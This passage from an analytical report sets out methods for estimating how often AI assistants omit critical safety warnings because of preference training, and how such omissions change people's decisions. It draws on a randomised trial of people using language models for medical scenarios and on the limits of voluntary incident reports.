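Each training run is one observation, however many questions the finished copy answers. Suppose the omission rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three copies in each group, the 95% margin for the difference between two groups is about 4.5 points, even with unlimited test questions. Eight copies in each group would reduce the margin to about 2.1 points. Training that many copies of a large model is expensive, so researchers would probably have to run the experiment on small models first.

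A study also needs to define in advance how small a difference counts as no effect, such as less than 2 points. Otherwise, a small study that failed to detect a difference could be mistaken for evidence that labellers don't matter.

### From an omission rate to the number of people affected

Most questions to an assistant involve no danger, so the omission rate has to be combined with how often hazards come up. If 2% of questions involve one and the assistant omits a critical item in 10% of its answers to them, the result is

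0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

or two answers in every 1,000. An assistant that answers ten million questions a day would give 20,000 such answers. The 2% is only an assumption here, and if the true share were 0.5% or 5%, the result would change in proportion.

The figure covers omissions from any cause. If the supervised version omits an item 6% of the time and the preference-trained version omits it 10% of the time, preference training adds 0.8 affected answers per 1,000. If the supervised version instead omits the item 15% of the time, preference training prevents one affected answer per 1,000.

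The measured omission rate also depends on the mix of hazards tested. Suppose 95% of hazard questions concern familiar risks, with an omission rate of 8%, and 5% concern rare but deadly ones, with a rate of 40%. The overall rate is 9.6%, but testing equal numbers of both kinds without weighting the results would give 24%. Extra questions about deadly hazards are still worth collecting, since a random sample would contain too few, but their results should also be reported separately.

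### From a missing fact to a harmful decision

Some readers already know about generator fumes, and others will ignore a warning, so only a test with human readers can show how much an omission changes what people do.

The closest example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised trial in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

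| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Compared with people using a model, people using their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right course of action about as often.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone. This was partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

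More information was lost after the model had answered. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition learned it from the model, nearly half of the people whose conversations mentioned one still failed to name it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people were not much better at picking out the correct ones. So the owner may still miss a warning about carbon monoxide if the assistant mentions it among several lesser cautions.

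When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. How well it did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on the same scenario. This is a reason to distrust Cahyono's finding that missing warnings barely changed users' plans, because a language model also played the user in that study.

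The trial doesn't isolate the effect of an omission or of training. No participant used a model from before preference training. The trial also used models from 2024 and mostly common conditions, and the participants acted out a scenario without the fear that real symptoms cause.

A trial to measure the effect of omissions could give one group of readers an answer with the critical item and another group the same answer without it. A third group would use their normal sources, because an incomplete answer might still be better than what people find by themselves. Each person would then say what they planned to do next, and judges who didn't know which group the person was in would mark the plan as safe or unsafe. Detecting a rise in unsafe plans from 20% to 30% would take about 290 people per group.

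If the trial found that 10-point rise, two affected answers per 1,000 would lead to one additional unsafe plan per 5,000 questions. Most unsafe plans don't result in an injury, so the last step, estimating injuries from unsafe plans, would require accident statistics for each hazard.

### What incident reports can add

Reports of people harmed after using an assistant can show that a failure happens and how. They may also reveal hazards that no expert thought to list. A sudden run of similar reports after a new model's release would be a good reason to test that model.

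Reports of accidents that followed conversations with a model can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended safely or how many accidents went unreported. Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. Under official guidance, companies should not use such reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

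Silent omissions are especially likely to go unreported. Someone who falls ill from generator fumes may never learn that the assistant should have warned them, and the hospital will record carbon monoxide poisoning without asking where the advice came from. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. News coverage can also cause a burst of reports when the model hasn't changed.

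### Findings that would change the estimate

Any estimate of how many omissions labellers cause should move in response to these results:

| Result | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The preference-trained version omits more than the supervised one on the same questions | Higher, though rules or AI graders could be the cause |
| Copies trained on general labellers' choices omit more than copies trained on experts' choices | Higher, and this points to what labellers know |
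| The base model already omits the same items at the same rate | Lower |
| Every version also fails the neutral questions | Lower, because the knowledge was absent before preference training |
| The copies differ by less than the limit set in advance, and the positive control worked | Lower |
| Experts find omissions that the automatic grader missed, mostly in the preference-trained version | Higher |

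Outsiders can do much of this work with models whose developers publish each version, or with small models they train themselves, but the results might not apply to the leading commercial assistants. Only the developers of those assistants have the intermediate versions, the reward models, the labellers' choices (including discarded ones), the instructions given to labellers and any record of the labellers' expertise.

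Developers also hold the conversations that would show how often hazards come up. Public collections of chats can give a rough figure, but the people who contribute to them may ask different questions from ordinary users. A developer could get a reliable figure without publishing private conversations by letting outside experts classify a random sample on its systems and releasing only the counts for each type of hazard.
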